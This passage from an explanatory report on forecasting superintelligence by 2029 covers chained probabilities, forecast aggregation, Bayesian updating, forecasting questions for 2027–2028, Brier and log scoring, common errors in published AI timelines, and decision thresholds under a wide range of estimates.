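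#### How multiplying can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can give too low a result. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%, though each step sounds likely. For the product to reach 50%, each step needs a probability of about 93%, and people rarely give such high figures for anything uncertain. A critic can therefore make almost any forecast look very unlikely by splitting it into enough steps.

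The steps also depend on each other. Suppose a forecaster with the middle view estimates the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2029 without assuming that AI has automated research. She should say about 25%, which already accounts for the 50% chance of automation. If she then multiplies by 0.5 for the automation step, she counts that step twice and gets 13%.

A chain of steps also leaves out other routes to superintelligence. AI might take over research in early 2029 and still reach superintelligence by December, or people might build it without full automation. If these routes together have a 5% chance of succeeding when the automation step fails, they add about two percentage points to the middle result.

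### Combining the three results

The simple average of the three results is

(4% + 19% + 58%) ÷ 3 = 27%.

The other common method averages odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so the three results become 0.042, 0.231 and 1.358. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product, about 0.236, and converting it back gives

0.236 ÷ 1.236 = 19%.

The methods give different results because the simple average depends mostly on the largest figure. The fast result supplies more than 70% of the total, and the average would hardly change if the sceptic said 1% instead of 4%. On the odds scale that change is large, because it cuts the odds by about a factor of four, from 1:24 to 1:99.

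*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default but allows exceptions. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the simple average, using the example of two experts who give probabilities of 1% and 10%. The simple average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If exactly one of the experts is right and we have no idea which, the simple average follows from the rules of probability. The geometric mean makes more sense when each forecaster has seen different evidence and all of them are roughly calibrated.

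One extreme forecaster can also easily distort the geometric mean. Replacing the sceptic's 4% with 0.01% would lower it from 19% to 3%, but would lower the simple average only to 25%. Replacing the fast result with 99.99%, close to Musk's "~100%", would raise the geometric mean to 82% and the simple average to 41%.

The three sets here are rival accounts of how AI research works, and at most one can be close to the truth. That favours the arithmetic mean over the geometric mean, but the fast set deserves less weight because it rests heavily on one study of one company, METR's assessment of Anthropic. With weights of 40% for the sceptical set, 40% for the middle one and 20% for the fast one, the average is 21%. This is close to the geometric mean, so 20% is a reasonable working estimate. The weights are a judgement, and swapping those of the sceptical and fast sets would raise the average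 to about 31%.

### Checks for consistency

Paul Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. If the chance stayed the same each year, the probability over three years would be

1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27 ≈ 70%.

This agrees with the fast set, which gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% before allowing for delay. Anyone who accepts a one-in-three chance per year but only a 20% chance by the end of 2029 has to explain why the yearly chance would fall so quickly.

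One possible explanation is that a year without superintelligence would be evidence against the theory behind the forecast. Christiano puts the chance that AI progress keeps accelerating at about two thirds. Suppose superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving each year if progress keeps accelerating, and no chance in the next three years if it doesn't. The probability for the first year is still one third, but the probability over three years is 2/3 × (1 − 0.5³) = 58%.

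A second check compares the estimate with forecasts of AGI, which set an upper limit. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2034 of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Linear interpolation gives about 32% by 2029, which is consistent with a 20% chance of superintelligence. But 20% exceeds the roughly 6% for agreed AGI that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implied in the spring of 2026, so anyone who gives 20% has to believe that the panel's dates were much too late. That belief is defensible, because the panel answered before METR's study and the Riemann proof, and its experts had already underestimated benchmark progress. Still, disagreeing with several hundred informed people is a good reason not to go much above 20%.

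### A distribution over years

A single probability for 2029 doesn't show what the forecaster expects after that year. The table divides the full 100% between time periods and the possibility that nobody ever builds superintelligence.

| Period | Probability in the period | Total by its end |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 7% | 11% |
| 2029 | 9% | 20% |
| 2030 | 7% | 27% |
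| 2031–2035 | 14% | 41% |
| 2036–2050 | 16% | 57% |
| 2051–2100 | 16% | 73% |
| After 2100 or never | 27% | 100% |

The yearly probability peaks around 2029 for two reasons. If the feedback loop in AI research is as strong as proponents of the fast position believe, it should produce superintelligence soon. If it is weak, progress will probably slow when companies can no longer multiply their spending on chips. The share for "after 2100 or never" is larger than the panel's 20% chance of no agreed AGI before 2100 because superintelligence is harder to achieve than AGI.

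The most likely single year in this distribution is 2029, but the median is 2044, so two readers could correctly quote dates 15 years apart from the same table. The median moves to 2034 if the forecaster leaves out the 27% probability that superintelligence doesn't arrive by 2100.

#### The any-human and all-humans claims

Musk has given several dates for his any-human claim. In the table, the chance that AI reaches that level is 4% by the end of 2027, the latest date he gave in Davos, 11% by the end of 2028, the outer limit he gave in September, and 20% by the end of 2029. The resolution criteria also require public evidence and limit the cost of computing. If an AI good enough to pass has a 90% chance of meeting those conditions in time, the probability of a Yes is about 18%.

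The all-humans claim needs more time and more ability. The collective test takes up to a year, so the AI has to exist by about the end of 2028. It must then outdo a decade of human research in every field, including some that depend on slow experiments. An even chance of that seems generous. The result is

11% × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 5%.

If the deadline were a year later, as in Musk's "by 2030", the same calculation would start from 20% and give 9%.

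### Updating when news arrives

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a forecast. In its simplest form,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A 20% forecast has odds of 1 to 4. Evidence that is twice as likely if superintelligence is coming by 2029 changes them to 2 to 4, which is a probability of 33%.

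As an example, suppose outside evaluators find by the end of 2027 that AI has doubled the pace of progress at a second company, as METR found at Anthropic. A forecaster might give this a 60% chance if superintelligence is coming by 2029 and a 30% chance otherwise. The ratio is 2, so the finding would raise her forecast from 20% to 33%. If no such finding appears, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.7 and her forecast falls to 12.5%. She expects the finding with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 36%, and the average of her two possible future forecasts is

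0.36 × 33.3% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 20%.

This always holds. A forecaster who expects the news to raise her estimate on average should have raised it already.

#### Choosing the ratio

It helps to write down how likely a piece of news would be if superintelligence is near, and how likely if it isn't, before the news arrives, because afterwards almost any event looks like something one's own theory predicted. The ratio of the two probabilities matters more than how surprising the event is. Lifland and his colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance to the speedup they now infer from METR's study. That is strong evidence that something in the model was wrong, but the ratio could still be small if the speedup was also very unlikely on the view that superintelligence is near.

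They updated the model by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. This gave a median date of February 2027 for a SAR. The date moved later when they also required a speedup by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. This filtering treats an uncertain measurement as exact, and it relies on the rest of a model that has just failed badly. They describe their search for the cause of the failure as highly preliminary.

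The less reliable the evidence, the smaller its ratio should be. Suppose the pace has an 80% chance of doubling if superintelligence is near and a 20% chance if it is not, a ratio of 4. Suppose evaluators report a doubling 80% of the time when one has happened and 30% of the time when none has. The chance of a report is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70% if superintelligence is near and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40% if it is not. The ratio for the report is therefore 1.75, compared with 4 for the doubling itself.

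Anthropic's redactions make this discount hard to judge in METR's case. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that study, agrees that the debate needs far more and better evidence.

#### Counting the same news twice

The day after METR's report appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a simple extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. Lifland's team and Christiano also relied on the report when they changed their forecasts. A reader who counted the report and these three reactions as four pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would multiply her odds by 16 and go from 20% to 80%. The report alone would take her to 33%.

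The weight of each new item depends on how much more likely it was if superintelligence is near than if it isn't, *given everything already counted*. Once the report was out, alarmed reactions were almost certain either way, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Mother Jones also points out that the people most worried about AI takeover are a small circle, and that Cotra and Christiano are married to each other.

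Different methods can also rely on the same evidence. Lifland and his colleagues list simple extrapolations that mostly predict a SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between these extrapolations is weaker evidence than it looks, because they largely extend the same recent acceleration and will probably all fail if it stops. This section's 20% estimate already accounts for METR's study and the mathematics of late 2026, so neither is a reason to raise it again.

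Announcements that people already expect carry little new information. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. She believes the company has already crossed it. A formal declaration would make headlines but should hardly change the forecast of anyone who has read her post.

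### Questions for 2027 and 2028

The questions below have deadlines before 2029, so the answers can help show by then whether a forecaster understands AI progress. Each question concerns something that should happen on the way to superintelligence. The forecasts are illustrations that fit the 20% estimate.

| Deadline | Counts as Yes if | Forecast | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | METR measures a 50% time horizon of at least 300 hours | 50% | Benchmark trend |
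| End of 2027 | AI is 80% reliable on tasks of at least two hours that OpenAI's own staff give it | 30% | Real work |
| End of 2027 | Outside evaluators find that AI has doubled the pace of progress at a company other than Anthropic | 36% | Automation |
| End of 2027 | Evaluators with inside access agree that a company has a SAR | 20% | Automation |
| End of 2028 | Evaluators with inside access agree that a company has a SAR | 40% | Automation |
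| End of 2028 | AI wins at least 100 of 200 contests in a trial run of the any-human test | 30% | Breadth |
| End of 2028 | Given only the problem statements, AI solves three of 20 open problems that specialists outside mathematics and computing chose in advance | 30% | Breadth |
| End of 2028 | The United States or China halts training of the most capable models for at least six months | 10% | No delay |

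The first two thresholds distinguish the faster trends from the slower ones. If METR's time horizon is 40 hours in November 2026, it will reach about 490 hours by the end of 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or about 145 hours if it doubles every seven. If the task length for OpenAI's staff is 16 minutes in October 2026, it will reach about three hours by then if it doubles every four months, or just over one hour if it doubles every seven.

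The question about OpenAI's staff also shows how an intermediate result changes the forecast for 2029. Suppose a Yes has a 10% chance under the sceptical set, 35% under the middle set and 60% under the fast set. With the weights used earlier, the overall chance of a Yes is 30%. A Yes would lower the weight of the sceptical set from 40% to 13% and raise that of the fast set from 20% to 40%. The chance of superintelligence by the end of 2029 would then rise from 21% to 32%, while a No would lower it to 16%.

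Some milestones are hard to turn into forecasting questions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses an "Automated Coder", which exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This is hard to check because no company will test that choice. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, although estimates of this often depend on engineers' own reports.

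Judges need access as well. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access, but the company can change that policy. Question writers should therefore specify in advance what happens if the data stop coming. Voiding the question is safer than counting it as a No, because companies may become more secretive as their models improve.

### Scoring the answers

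The Brier score distinguishes poorly between extreme forecasts. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem like a Millennium problem by December 2027. If judges rule that this has happened, his Brier score is 0.93² = 0.86. A forecaster who gave 0.1% would score 1.00, only slightly worse, although Todd considered the event 70 times as likely.

The logarithmic score, or log score, separates them more clearly. It is

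−ln(p),

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower is better. Todd would score 2.66 and the other forecaster 6.91. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.69. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens has an infinite score, and no later success can repair the average. Like the Brier score, the log score rewards people for saying what they believe.

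Eight questions are too few to measure calibration. A forecaster can get more by answering each question for several dates and thresholds, though answers that depend on the same trend will tend to be right or wrong together. The table shows an invented forecaster who has made 40 such forecasts.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Happened | Actual frequency | Average Brier score | Average log score |
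|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| All | 40 | 18 | 45% | 0.23 | 0.68 |

She can tell likely events from unlikely ones, since the actual frequency rises with her stated probability. But she is overconfident at both ends. Events she gives a 10% chance happen 20% of the time, and those she gives 90% happen 70% of the time. Her overall scores are barely better than the 0.25 and 0.69 she would get for always saying 50%. With ten forecasts in each row, some of her apparent overconfidence could be luck. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would still see seven or fewer successes in the 90% row about 7% of the time.

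Her ten most confident forecasts show what it costs to claim near-certainty. Seven came true, and her scores for them would have been as follows:

| If she had said | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 99.9% | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite |

Saying 99.9% instead of 90% improves the log score by about 0.10 for each success and worsens it by 4.6 for each miss. The higher forecast therefore improves a forecaster's average score only if they are right at least 44 times for every miss. Musk gave "~100%" to a revolutionary event with no precedent, after missing many deadlines. If the true chance of that event by the end of 2030 is 9%, a forecast of 99.9% has an expected log score of 6.3, compared with 0.3 for a forecast of 9% (lower is better).

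### Common errors in published forecasts

Readers often mistake a forecast's most likely year for its median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described one possible future in detail in *AI 2027*. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. By then the misunderstanding had spread. When Kokotajlo gave later dates, Marcus called the scenario "officially" postponed and reported that a White House adviser felt misled.

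Marcus made a different mistake in the same article. He noted that Kokotajlo now thought AGI would *probably* not arrive this decade, then stated flatly that it would not arrive in Trump's second term. Evidence that lowers a probability from 50% to 20% does not lower it to zero. Without a number, a sceptic's denial is as hard to score as an enthusiast's promise. Patel's positive prediction for 2030 also lacks a probability, and "by 2030" could mean by the start of that year or by the end of it.

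Headlines tend to drop conditions. The full title of the November update by Lifland and his colleagues says that it looks as if the intelligence explosion "will happen in 2027 after all". In the text, they give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Repeating the title as a forecast presents a conditional probability of about one half as a fact.

Many retellings also change what the forecast is about. Alexander's 25% by 2027 is for AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, not for superintelligence or mass unemployment. He separately estimates how long it will take until AI actually does half of those jobs, and gives only a 25% chance that it will take less than three years. A reader can catch most such changes by looking for the exact milestone, deadline, probability and conditions. If any of these is missing, the forecast is not ready to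 use in a calculation.

### Deciding with a wide range

The three sets of inputs give probabilities from 4% to 58%, and no calculation will narrow that range much before the 2027 results come in. Someone who has to decide now can work out the probability at which their decision would change. A precaution that costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if superintelligence arrived by 2029 is worth taking when the probability of that arrival is above *C* ÷ *L*.

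Suppose a government agency can spend $10 million on an emergency plan that would save $1 billion if superintelligence came by 2029. The plan is worth funding if the probability is above 1%. Even the sceptical result is four times that, so the agency can act without settling the argument between Naam and Lifland. Now suppose a 30-year-old worker is thinking of ending her pension contributions because she expects AI to make money irrelevant. She would be much worse off if she were wrong, so she might need to be 90% sure. Even the fast result is far below that, so she should keep saving.

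The range of probabilities matters when the threshold for acting falls inside it. For example, a company might consider rebuilding its business around AI that does not exist yet, which would be worth the cost only if the probability were above 30%. It can pay for the parts that would be useful anyway, postpone the parts it could not undo, and decide in advance which results at the end of 2027 would change its plan. Waiting is also risky, because under the fast view much of the time for preparation will be gone by then.

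Mowshowitz applies the same thinking to plans for AI safety. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it depends on a 2027 arrival and has no fallback if progress is slower.
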